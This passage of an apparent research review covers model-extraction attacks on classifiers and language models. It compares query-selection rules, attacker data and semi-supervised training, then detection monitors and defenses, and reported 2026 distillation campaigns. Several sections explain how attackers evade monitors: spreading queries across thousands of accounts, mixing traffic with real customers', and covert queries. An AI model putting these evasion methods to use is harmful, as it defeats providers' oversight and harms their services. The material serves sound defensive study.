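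The attack also needs a category for every picture in the pool, unlike the selection rules in Pal and colleagues' experiments. Later work sometimes dropped the policy. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) tests a defense against Knockoff Nets with queries in random order, partly because adaptive sequences are easier to detect, and describes this simpler attack's performance as state of the art.

### Marich with weak and strong substitutes

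Karmakar and Basu tested Marich, their three-filter attack, with hard labels and ten runs per setting. They compared it with random querying, k-center and three forms of uncertainty sampling: entropy, margin and least confidence. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the copies' accuracy across runs. The CIFAR-10 victim is a ResNet, a common deep image classifier, and the news classifier is built on BERT.

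| Victim | Substitute | Pool | Queries | Random | Best other rule | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | Logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9 ± 5.7% | 52.6 ± 3.6% (margin) | 74.0 ± 6.0% |
| Logistic regression, digits | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 69.2 ± 3.7% | 79.1 ± 1.8% (entropy) | 81.1 ± 0.6% |
| Small network, digits | Small network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 82.5 ± 4.9% | 85.5 ± 2.5% (least confidence) | 86.8 ± 1.6% |
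| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Small network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7 ± 2.6% | 42.1 ± 1.4% (least confidence) | 56.1 ± 1.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained ResNet | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5 ± 2.0% | 70.7 ± 0.1% (k-center) | 71.7 ± 0.9% |
| BERT, news | Pretrained BERT | News articles | 474 | 76.3 ± 16.8% | 79.3 ± 12.7% (entropy) | 85.5 ± 6.0% |

(For the second row, the text of the paper gives Marich 86.83%, which looks like a slip, since it is the figure for the third row.)

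Marich had the highest mean in every row, and its lead over random querying ranged from 1.2 to 27 points. The fourth and fifth rows have the same victim, pool and budget, but different substitutes. Replacing the small network with a pretrained ResNet raised the accuracy of random querying by 30 points and cut Marich's lead from 15.5 points to 1.2. Random querying with the ResNet was far more accurate than Marich with the small network.

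With ten runs each, the standard error of the 1.2-point lead is about 0.7 points. On the news classifier, the lead is 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.6. So the average gain could plausibly be chance in both cases where the substitute was a pretrained model. But Marich was more consistent. On the news classifier, its results varied about a third as much as random querying's, which matters to an attacker who can make only one run.

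The older rules did less well here than in the experiments of Pal and colleagues. They did worse than random querying in seven of 24 comparisons, and k-center accounted for three of the seven. When the attacker queried the digit classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs, k-center was 13 points behind random querying. One possible reason is that k-center favors inputs far from everything else, which may be poor queries when the pool has nothing to do with the victim's task and the substitute has been trained on only a few hundred answers.

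The attack mainly aims to reproduce the victim's distribution of predictions, and its advantage was clearer on this measure than on accuracy. Karmakar and Basu report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was at least two to four times lower than with the other rules. Agreement on the predicted class ranged from about the same as with the other rules to around 30% higher.

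It is hard to tell from these results whether Marich would beat the best rules that Pal and colleagues tested, because the experiments differ. Pal and colleagues measure agreement, start at 10,000 queries, retrain the substitute from scratch in each round, and give it the victim's architecture. Karmakar and Basu mainly measure accuracy, stop below 8,500 queries, continue training the previous round's substitute, and in some tests use a different architecture. Even the random baselines differ when both send ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Pal and colleagues report 63.75% agreement with 10,000 queries, while Karmakar and Basu report 40.7% or 70.5% accuracy with 8,429, depending on the substitute.

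Karmakar and Basu say they could not compare Marich with the attack of Pal and colleagues because it needs the victim's full probabilities. But the main results of that attack use hard labels, so a direct test would have been possible. Karmakar and Basu also say the attack needs 10,000 queries to get started, although this is only the smallest budget that Pal and colleagues tried. The Marich experiments therefore include no comparison with DeepFool, either alone or combined with k-center.

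### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues state in their 2025 survey that the efficiency of substitute training depends heavily on the query strategy. The measurements support this for linear and kernel models, for weak substitutes, and for pools that contain the victim's training data. When the substitute is a good pretrained model and the pool comes from a different source, the lead of selection rules over random querying on images is closer to one point.

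Newer rules may do better, but they often come as part of a larger attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Army of Thieves, which uses several substitute models and selects queries by how uncertain the models are as a group and how much their labels differ. Another attack, AugSteal, filters the pool, selects queries and mixes images to create new ones. Comparing all of AugSteal with random querying wouldn't show how much of the gain comes from selection.

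The same problem arises with language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six attacks under the same query budget. Two of them, Model Leeching and QEDKS, construct their own prompts, while the others take matching prompts from a fixed pool. Each attack also keeps its own training procedure, so a difference between two extracted models could come from either the prompts or the training.

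*ATOM* (2025) notes that there are still relatively few extraction attacks on graph neural networks, which classify nodes in a network, such as users or web pages. It therefore adapts active-learning rules, including one that ranks nodes and queries only the top ones, to simulate realistic attacks for training a detector. These simulations assume that attackers will select their queries, but they don't measure how many queries selection would save.

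*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) is the broadest recent test on images. It attacks three CIFAR-10 models with hard labels and budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 queries, using random selection, active learning, augmented inputs, and active learning combined with augmented inputs. The paper reports that active learning can improve an attack whose pool consists of 45,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion. At the largest budget it makes no difference, because the attacker queries the entire pool. Of the 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers that the paper lists, only 18 use any method to reduce the number of queries, and eight use active learning.

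Small gains from a selection rule are hard to establish in this setting because agreement didn't always rise with more queries. Against the most accurate victim, random querying with generated images gave 72.14% agreement after 5,000 queries, 69.16% after 20,000 and 74.00% after 45,000. A two-point gain at one budget may come from the same kind of fluctuation.

The choice of substitute again mattered more. Oliynyk and colleagues also queried this victim with random images from CIFAR-10 itself. After 1,000 queries, a small network trained from scratch reached 48.16% agreement, while a ResNet with ImageNet weights reached 82.68%. By interpolation, the small network would have needed about 15,000 queries to reach the same agreement as the ResNet. Part of this difference may come from the architecture, but downloading a pretrained ResNet requires no queries, and here it reduced the number the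 attacker needed by more than 90%.

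## How much the attacker's own data explains

Starting from a pretrained substitute model can save an attacker thousands of queries, and so can having suitable inputs. Shafran and colleagues argue that such data accounts for most of the success of published extraction attacks, and that the rule for choosing queries contributes much less. On this view, an attacker who copies a model with few queries often already had inputs much like the victim's training data, and used the victim model only to label them in place of human annotators.

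Three components describe an attacker: the in-distribution data it holds, any other data it holds, and its policy for picking the next query. Even random querying benefits from a well-matched pool, so an experiment that changes both the policy and the data can't show which one reduced the number of queries. *MeaeQ* (2023) notes that several attacks, including Knockoff Nets and Marich, drew their queries from data related to the victim's training set. For example, BBC News articles were used to copy a classifier trained on AG News, another news collection.

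Shafran and colleagues' classifier, which has one straight boundary piece among the real inputs and four more pieces elsewhere, shows the value of this knowledge. The piece among the real inputs has one parameter, its slope, and each further piece adds two, its slope and its starting point. Copying one, three or five pieces therefore means fitting one, five or nine parameters, which takes two, six or ten queries. No selection policy can eliminate this difference for an attacker who doesn't know which pieces matter.

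### Break-even prices

Shafran and colleagues also compare the price of queries with the price of human labels, which they put at $2,400. An attacker without data who sends 20 million synthetic queries breaks even at

$2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012 per query.

An attacker who holds 3,000 relevant images breaks even at

$2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 per query,

a price almost 6,700 times as high. (The $2,400 is Amazon's figure. With Google Cloud's, $2,000, the limits are $0.0001 and $0.67.)

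Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction is just within the first limit. But for image recognition, Oliynyk and colleagues give a 2023 price of about $0.001 per query, with discounts after the first million, so 20 million queries would cost up to $20,000. An attacker with no photographs, however, would have to collect them as well as pay for labels to train a model honestly, which raises the price at which synthetic queries break even.

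The second limit makes extraction look more profitable than it is for an attacker who already has images. Spread over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $2,400 is 4.8 cents per image. At that rate, having people label the attacker's 3,000 images would cost $144, so the attacker should compare the price of a query with 4.8 cents, not 80 cents. At $0.001 per query, the victim's answers cost $3, and the attacker saves $141.

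### A victim with a second model for unfamiliar inputs

Shafran and colleagues built a hybrid victim to keep unrelated photographs from revealing anything about a model's real task. The real model answers inputs that resemble its training data, and a different model answers all others. Customers with ordinary inputs notice no difference, but an attacker who sends only unfamiliar inputs learns nothing about the model those customers use. The attacker's copy may fit every answer and still imitate the wrong model, and no policy for selecting queries can prevent this if the pool contains no familiar inputs.

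Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data outweighs other factors, such as the policy. An attacker with 10% of the data obtained a copy with 79.21% accuracy, compared with 95.54% for the victim. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, so this attacker needs 1/4,000 as many queries as Truong and colleagues' attack, which used 20 million and produced a copy nine points more accurate.

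The hybrid victim is designed to make unfamiliar queries useless to an attacker, but ordinary victims do leak information through such queries, as Pal and colleagues' attacks with ImageNet photographs showed. A comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues lists a stronger result for Copycat CNN, a 2018 attack that used 3.4 million photographs from other domains to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The copy was 94.0% accurate, against 95.3% for the victim. An attacker therefore does not need in-distribution data against a victim that answers every query from one network.

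Data from other domains is less dependable, though. In the same comparison, an attack with 100,000 such images produced a copy with 88.2% accuracy when the victim returned probabilities and 53.6% when it returned hard labels. A provider could also use the hybrid victim as a defense. The provider would need a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar inputs, and honest customers with unusual inputs would get answers from the wrong model.

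### The same attack with three sources of images

*Attackers Can Do Better* allows a more direct comparison of data and selection, because Oliynyk and colleagues also varied the image source while keeping the victim and the pretrained substitute the same. The queries came from CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a more varied collection with the same ten classes), or Stable Diffusion. The table shows agreement for random queries, followed by the reported score for optimized ones (active learning, augmented inputs or both).

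| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% → 84.23% | 71.49% → 71.99% | 66.32% → 68.24% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% → 89.20% | 82.24% → 83.03% | 69.52% → 74.20% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% → 91.93% | 84.69% → 85.95% | 73.40% → 78.55% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% → 92.89% | 87.52% → 88.69% | 76.19% → 78.79% |

With random queries, replacing generated images with CIFAR-10 raised agreement by 17 points on average, and replacing CINIC-10 with CIFAR-10 raised it by seven. Optimizing the queries added about one point with either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10 and 3.6 points with generated images. A thousand random CIFAR-10 images gave a better copy than 20,000 optimized generated images.

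This supports Shafran and colleagues, but the attacker in the CIFAR-10 column is very strong. Its training and validation images together make up the whole CIFAR-10 training set, on which the victim was trained. The CINIC-10 column is closer to what a real attacker could collect.

An attacker without real data also has trouble measuring how closely the copy matches the victim. With 45,000 generated images, the copy agreed with the victim on 92.94% of held-out generated images but only 77.28% of real test images. With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated the copy, since agreement was 77.88% on held-out images and 89.64% on the real test images.

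Selection matters more when the attacker's pool contains relevant data but the attacker doesn't know which examples are relevant. In Knockoff Nets, for example, the learned policy gained most when the pool included the victims' training images. Selection then meant finding the in-distribution data, so the first and third components of the attacker can't be cleanly separated.

### Training on the inputs left in the pool

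An attacker with plenty of relevant data can also train on the inputs it has no query budget to label. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, a semi-supervised learning method that trains on labelled and unlabelled inputs together. For each unlabelled image, MixMatch averages the substitute's predictions over several altered versions of the image and sharpens the average into a more confident guess. It then trains the substitute on this guess as if the victim had returned it.

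| Victim's task | Training data | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Queried images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| House numbers | Queried and unqueried images | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried and unqueried images | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

The table gives agreement with the victim. On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch produced higher agreement than 4,000 without it, a sixteenfold reduction in queries. By comparison, the best selection rules in Pal and colleagues' experiments typically saved around 30%. But Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's entire training set without its labels, so the victim served purely as a labelling oracle. At 4.8 cents per image, human labels for the 250 queried images would have cost $12.

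Semi-supervised training reduces the number of queries a selection rule can save, because both methods exploit the structure of the unqueried pool. Suppose the pool consists of ten tight groups of images, one per class. Random querying takes about 29 queries on average to reach every group, and an ideal selection rule takes ten. If the substitute can predict the rest of a group from one label, selection saves only 19 queries. If it needs hundreds of labels per group, choosing them well could save many more. The two methods may also favor different inputs. Selection rules often pick ambiguous or isolated images, whereas a label for a typical image helps the substitute predict the classes of many others.

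Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless consider the two methods complementary, and an attacker can use one after the other. *Army of Thieves* (2023) selects queries in about ten rounds and, once the budget runs out, trains on guessed labels for the remaining images. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, this attack reached 84.12% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 hard labels, compared with 78.36% for the attack of Pal and colleagues. *Army of Thieves* also combines several substitute models, so the difference doesn't show how much selection still adds.

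*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), whose tests included Microsoft's prediction service, found that active learning often did worse than the basic attack when queries were few, and always did worse on one dataset of facial expressions. At small budgets, semi-supervised training generally raised agreement with the victim on ordinary inputs but lowered it on adversarial examples, by 2.9% in one case. Training on guessed labels seems to smooth over the sharply curved parts of the victim's boundary, which the attacker needs to copy to construct adversarial examples.

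### Expensive labels and the victim's mistakes

Model extraction can be worthwhile even if it saves the attacker only the cost of labels. Shafran and colleagues concede this for medical data, which experts must label. If a hospital has 3,000 unlabelled scans and a specialist charges $10 to assess each one, human labels would cost $30,000. A prediction service that charges $0.001 per answer would label them all for $3.

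The victim's answers can also be better training data than human labels. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose owner had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 images. A large ResNet trained on these images with human labels placed the true class among its five most likely classes for 83.50% of test images. Training on the victim's probabilities instead of the labels raised this to 84.81%. Adding unlabelled images and training the network to recognize how far each image had been rotated raised it to 86.17%.

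The same experiment shows why extraction results should be compared with a baseline that uses no queries. When the attacker used all 1.3 million ImageNet images, a network trained only on the human labels reached 95.11% on a five-class measure of agreement with the victim. Querying the victim for every image raised this by about one percentage point, to 96.24%. Nearly all the agreement therefore came from learning the same task.

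An attacker who trains a separate model with human labels gets a good classifier but has no particular reason to expect it to share the victim's mistakes. This is enough for an attacker who wants a working classifier, but some attackers want to know where the victim goes wrong. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance, in which the copy helps prepare another attack. A close copy can be used to construct adversarial examples, work out which records were in the training data, or inspect what the network has learned about its inputs.

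Agreement on ordinary test inputs is a poor measure of success for these purposes, because most of it comes from inputs that both models classify correctly. In one of the attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues, the copy had the same architecture as the victim and was trained on 45,000 of the victim's answers. It agreed with the victim on 98.44% of the test images that the victim classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the victim got wrong. Overall, it agreed on 93.50%. A classifier that was always right would have agreed with this victim on 93.61% without sending a query.

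### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Published results rarely separate these factors. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They sorted the attacks into 24 categories by the attacker's data, the victim's outputs, and whether the victim and substitute models had the same architecture. They consider comparisons fair only within a category, and the largest category contains at most 11 papers. 29 of the papers don't report whether the substitute started from pretrained weights.

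Copycat CNN's copy was more accurate with unrelated photographs than with related ones (94.0% against 90.0%), but the attack used 3.4 million unrelated photographs and only 269,000 related ones. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its quantity.

To measure what a selection rule contributes, an experiment should compare it with random querying from the same pool, against the same victim and with the same type of answer. Both attacks should use the same substitute model, starting weights and training method, including the same use of unqueried inputs. The budget should count every query, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including those used to label a validation set. Testing both ways of querying with two pools and two training methods, eight combinations in all, would show whether the rule still helps an attacker who has better data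 or trains on guessed labels.

Each combination also needs several runs. If agreement varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one attack is better. With eight independent runs of each attack, the standard error falls to one point. Testing all eight combinations would take 64 attacks, plus some models trained on the same data without any queries to measure how much agreement the attacker could get from that data alone.

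## Efficient queries and the chance of being detected

An attacker who wants to send fewer queries often has to send more unusual ones. The most informative inputs for copying a linear classifier lie almost exactly on its decision boundary, where few customers' inputs fall, so a provider that monitors its traffic may notice them. Ordinary-looking queries attract less attention, but the attacker needs more of them to make a good copy because each one reveals less about the model.

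The halfspace with 64 features shows how large the difference can be. Suppose customers' inputs are spread evenly over all directions and the attacker wants a copy that is wrong on one input in a thousand, which corresponds to an angle of 0.00314 radians between the copy's weights and the original's. Judging by the version-space method's results on handwritten digits, about 600 synthesized queries are enough. The last of them lie within about 0.003 of the boundary. Only 2% of customers' inputs fall that close, so an honest customer would send ten such queries in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

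| How the attacker picks queries | Queries for an error of 0.001 | What a provider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizes inputs near the copy's boundary | about 600 | Nearly every late query lies close to the boundary |
| Sends real inputs only where the remaining candidates disagree | about 8,800 | Each input is ordinary, but together they crowd into a shrinking band |
| Sends random real inputs | about 64,000 | Only the volume |

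The last two counts leave out constant factors. At Amazon's old price, the random queries would cost $6.40 and the synthesized ones $0.06, so the savings alone wouldn't push an attacker towards synthesized queries, which are more conspicuous. A limit of 1,000 queries a day might, because the random attack would then take 64 days. The gap in query counts also widens as the target error shrinks. For an error of one in a million, random querying takes about 64 million queries, while the lower bound for synthesized ones is about 1,150.

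### What monitors measure

Juuti and colleagues described the best-known monitor in *PRADA* (2018). For each new query, PRADA computes the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer. It then removes outliers and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose statistic W is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't. A low W triggers an alarm. Ordinary queries to a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier produced distances close to a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues chose this test over two others because it separated ordinary traffic from attacks most clearly.

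Jacobian-based augmentation moves every pixel value by the same amount λ, so the distances between queries cluster around one value instead of following a bell curve. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so with λ = 0.1 each altered copy lies about 0.1 · √3072 = 5.5 from its original, or slightly less if some pixels are already at the end of their range. *ACTIVETHIEF* reported that PRADA flagged augmentation-based queries after 210, 380 and 710 queries on three data sets, but did not flag 30,000 natural images.

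PRADA detects regular spacing between queries, so it can miss attacks that are unusual in other ways. It misses natural images from the wrong domain because the distances between them vary much as they do between a customer's own pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated Knockoff Nets by mixing CIFAR-100 images into the queries to a CIFAR-10 model, and found PRADA quite insensitive to them even when they made up 30% of the traffic. PRADA can also miss generated images. In *ES Attack* (2020), it detected none of 300,000 synthetic images sent to a digit classifier.

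In 2018, Kesarwani and colleagues proposed measuring what a customer could have learned. The provider trains a local model on each customer's queries and answers, much as an attacker would, and raises an alarm when this model captures too much information about the victim model. Another version measures how much of the input space the queries cover. The provider can also combine the queries of several customers to see what they could learn together. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, object that the local models take a lot of memory and that the method may raise many false alarms. An honest customer who sends many varied inputs also collects enough answers to train a good copy, even if the customer never trains one.

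*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, a monitor that compares a customer's last 100 queries with the victim's training data. VarDetect uses a neural network to compress each image into 32 numbers, trained so that the victim's training images fall in one region and noisy versions of them in another. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the customer's queries and the training images, which is near zero when the two sets follow the same distribution. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, VarDetect alerts the provider's security team. A single odd query doesn't trigger an alert, because honest customers occasionally send those too.

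With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect accepted honest customers, including some whose pictures showed classes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. It flagged attacks that used uniformly random images, altered real images or ImageNet photographs. When Pal and colleagues raised the threshold, the ImageNet photographs were the first to get through and the uniformly random images were the last. VarDetect therefore catches the natural images that PRADA misses, but they are the hardest of the three attacks for it to detect.

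FDINET, a monitor built by Yao and colleagues, measures how far each query lies from training images that the victim network classifies with high confidence, using the network's internal layers. A detector then uses these distances to classify the query as ordinary or malicious. It detected the data-free attack of Truong and colleagues with 100% accuracy. On traffic signs, it raised an alarm with an average confidence of 96.08% after 50 queries, which is very early in an attack that takes 20 million.

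A high detection rate is of limited use if the monitor also flags many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of them attackers. A monitor that catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1% of the other customers produces about 11,000 alarms. Ten out of eleven are false, so automatic bans would mostly hit honest customers. The VarDetect paper proposes several thresholds with alarms of increasing severity, so that people can review an account before the provider acts.

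Both VarDetect and FDINET treat similarity to the training data as a sign that a user is honest. An attacker who holds in-distribution data therefore sends the kind of queries they are built to admit, and also needs the fewest. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) put the number of queries needed to copy a CIFAR-10 model at under 10,000 with in-distribution data, up to 50,000 with natural images from elsewhere, up to 150,000 with altered images, and 20 million with synthesized ones.

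For deep networks, then, the strangest queries tend to be the least efficient, the reverse of what happens with a halfspace. The synthesized images, which are not placed near a known boundary, mostly teach the substitute model things it would have learned sooner from real photographs. Selection rules create some tension between efficiency and avoiding detection, but an attacker who returns to random querying needs only modestly more queries.

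### Making informative queries expensive

A provider can require more computation from customers whose queries reveal more about the model, without having to decide who is an attacker. In a scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues, a customer's computer must solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer, and the puzzle gets harder the more that customer's queries have revealed. The answers stay correct, so honest customers aren't misled as they would be if the provider falsified answers.

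The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system designed to slow down abuse of online services. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer must add an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of bits, and the only known way to find a suitable ending is to try one after another. This takes 2^k attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work, but the server can check a solution by computing one hash. The original HashCash raised the difficulty four zeros at a time, which multiplied the average work by 16. Dziedzic and colleagues raise it one zero at a time to control the waiting time more finely.

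To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains many "teacher" models on the victim's training data and lets them vote on the answer. A query on which the teachers agree costs little, while one that divides them costs more. If n₁ teachers vote for the winning class and n₂ for the only other one, and the provider adds random noise of size σ to each count, the probability that the noise changes the result is

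½ · erfc( (n₁ − n₂) / 2σ ),

where erfc is the complementary error function, which falls quickly towards zero as the gap grows. With 100 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 90 to 10 gives a probability of less than one in 100 million, but a vote of 55 to 45 gives 24%. The closer this probability is to zero, the less the query adds to the customer's total.

This measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much an answer reveals about individual training records. It is only a proxy for how much an attacker learns about the model. But teacher models tend to disagree on ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs, so the scheme imposes the largest burden for inputs that uncertainty sampling selects and for images from the wrong domain.

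The server compares each customer's total with that of a standard customer, who sends in-distribution inputs in random order, and sets the number of zeros accordingly. In tests with four data sets and eight attacks, the attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as those of ordinary customers. The required computation rose by a factor of up to 100 for attackers and up to two for ordinary customers. Six or seven additional zeros are enough for a hundredfold increase. If each query normally takes half a second, 10,000 queries take 83 minutes, and with a hundred times the computation they take almost six days on the same computer. An attacker with more computers can solve the puzzles sooner, so the defense increases the computation needed for extraction but doesn't limit how much an attacker can extract.

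The factor of two applies to ordinary customers who resemble the standard one. A hospital that sends only the scans on which its doctors disagree would probably also make the teachers disagree, and so pay more for each answer even though it isn't trying to copy the model. An attacker with in-distribution data looks like the standard customer and pays about the same. The server also has to know which queries come from the same customer, because it keeps a separate total for each one.

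Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense. These attackers had to choose queries that required little computation but revealed much about the model. These two goals conflict, which made the attacks less effective.

### A limit on watching queries

In theory, some attacks can use informative queries that look ordinary. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer considered a learner whose queries and answers are all visible to an observer. The learner should get a good copy of the function, while the observer learns nothing about the function or about what the learner was looking for. They constructed such learners for parity functions and decision trees.

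Ordinary query learning offers no such secrecy. Even a simple monitor could recognize the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for decision trees by its paired inputs. Canetti and Karchmer's learner disguises the structured inputs as random bit strings and hides the information needed to interpret the answers. An observer who could tell the disguised queries from random ones could also solve the *learning parity with noise* problem, which is to find a parity function's secret set of positions from random examples, some with wrong answers. No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently when the number of positions is large.

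Karchmer applied this to extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An *observational* defense, such as PRADA or VarDetect, examines the distribution of a customer's queries and decides whether to keep serving the customer. The defense is *complete* if honest customers can use the model freely and *sound* if attackers fail to copy the model.

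A defense could provide real security if it forced every customer to send inputs that both looked random and were random, since an attacker could then learn only passively. This would protect decision trees, because finding a tree that fits the labeled random inputs would take the attacker too much computing time, even though the queries would be easy to afford. It would protect a halfspace less, because fitting one to random examples is easy and the attacker only has to buy more labels.

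Karchmer proved that no efficient defense of this type can be both complete and sound for all victim models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A covert attack sends queries that the defense cannot distinguish from an honest customer's, so it must either serve the attacker or turn honest customers away. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms that run somewhat longer than polynomial time.
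- The defense itself runs in polynomial time. One with unlimited computing power could recognize the disguised queries.
- Honest customers send uniformly random bit strings. Karchmer extended the construction to other distributions with independent features, but only for functions that depend on a small number of the features.
- The defense looks only at the queries, and not at who sends them.

The theorem's assumption about honest customers doesn't hold for most real services, because photographs and sentences are far from random bit strings. The theorem also doesn't provide an attack on a deep image classifier. Its polynomial bounds can still allow a very large number of queries. The Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm needed roughly 17 million queries for a 20-leaf tree on 100 bits, even without disguising them. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a general proof that some efficient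 monitor of query distributions will stop every attack.

### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Monitors that check each account separately also need enough queries from that account to judge it. The campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 were spread over thousands of accounts. Their goal was *distillation*, which here means training a language model on answers from another company's model without permission. This goal is looser than high agreement because the attacker wants the victim model's abilities and doesn't need to reproduce its mistakes.

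Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes campaigns to five Chinese companies. It counts over 151 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot AI between May and July. DeepSeek accounted for over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, Zhipu for over 3.4 million in 17 days, and Xiaomi for over 400,000 in 20 days. These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the total Anthropic reported in February.

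OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign to extract its model's protected reasoning, the record of intermediate stethat the final answer leaves out. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot AI but, Johnson notes, published no technical evidence for the link.

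The average traffic per account varied widely. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported the Alibaba figures for April to June, which come from an earlier statement by Anthropic. The last column is calculated from the others and assumes the accounts shared the traffic equally.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
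| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI, relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account sent a request about every 100 seconds, day and night, which is easy to notice. But an account sending two queries a day would take 50 days to reach the 100 queries after which VarDetect makes its first check, and 25 days to reach FDINET's 50.

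The content of the queries can be ordinary too. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests on to Claude and saved some of the answers for training, though they also used prompts designed to extract Claude's reasoning. SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from resellers, who had recorded them while providing access to Claude. A company that buys such transcripts gets the victim's answers without sending those queries itself. A monitor that looks for strange inputs is unlikely to flag a genuine customer's conversation.

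These attackers apparently had little need to limit their queries. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Selecting queries more efficiently might therefore have made the campaigns smaller and harder to detect, although none of the reports measures this.

The companies rely heavily on information other than the individual query. In February, Anthropic described accounts with shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It connected campaigns to particular laboratories through IP addresses and request metadata. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A prompt that asks for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of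 coordinated accounts do not. Karchmer's theorem does not rule out this kind of detection, because it covers only defenses based on the queries themselves.

Banning accounts one by one achieves little when others can replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them all together. It can also require customers to verify their identity, which makes each new account harder to obtain.

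A single company still sees only its own traffic. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory describing campaigns that divide their requests among several providers and cloud platforms. The agencies recommend that companies compare data. They also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more than expected for their price.

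*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which doesn't require the provider to identify the attacker. A generative model computes its answer from the query and random noise, which is normally fresh for every request. This method instead derives the noise from the meaning of the query and the number of similar queries the account has already sent. If two accounts each send the same question for the first time, they get the same noise and hence the same answer. If one account repeats the question, it gets new noise each time. A customer with a single account therefore sees answers with the same probabilities as if every request got fresh noise.

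Under the defense, an attacker with many accounts collects duplicates. Suppose K accounts each request T images from a generator that takes no prompt. Without the defense, the attacker gets K · T independent images, and the gap between the copy's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defense, all accounts receive the same T images, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 50 accounts and 1,000 requests each, the attacker gets 1,000 different images instead of 50,000, and the bound on the gap is about seven times as large. To get more different images, the attacker has to send more queries from each account, which makes the accounts easier to detect.

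With prompts, the effect depends on how many different questions the attacker's task involves, because the accounts' answers overlap heavily only when they ask similar questions. In experiments with image generation, mathematics and programming, Diao and colleagues found that models trained on the coupled answers performed worse. The method has no effect on an ordinary classifier without added noise, because such a classifier already gives every account the same answer to the same input.
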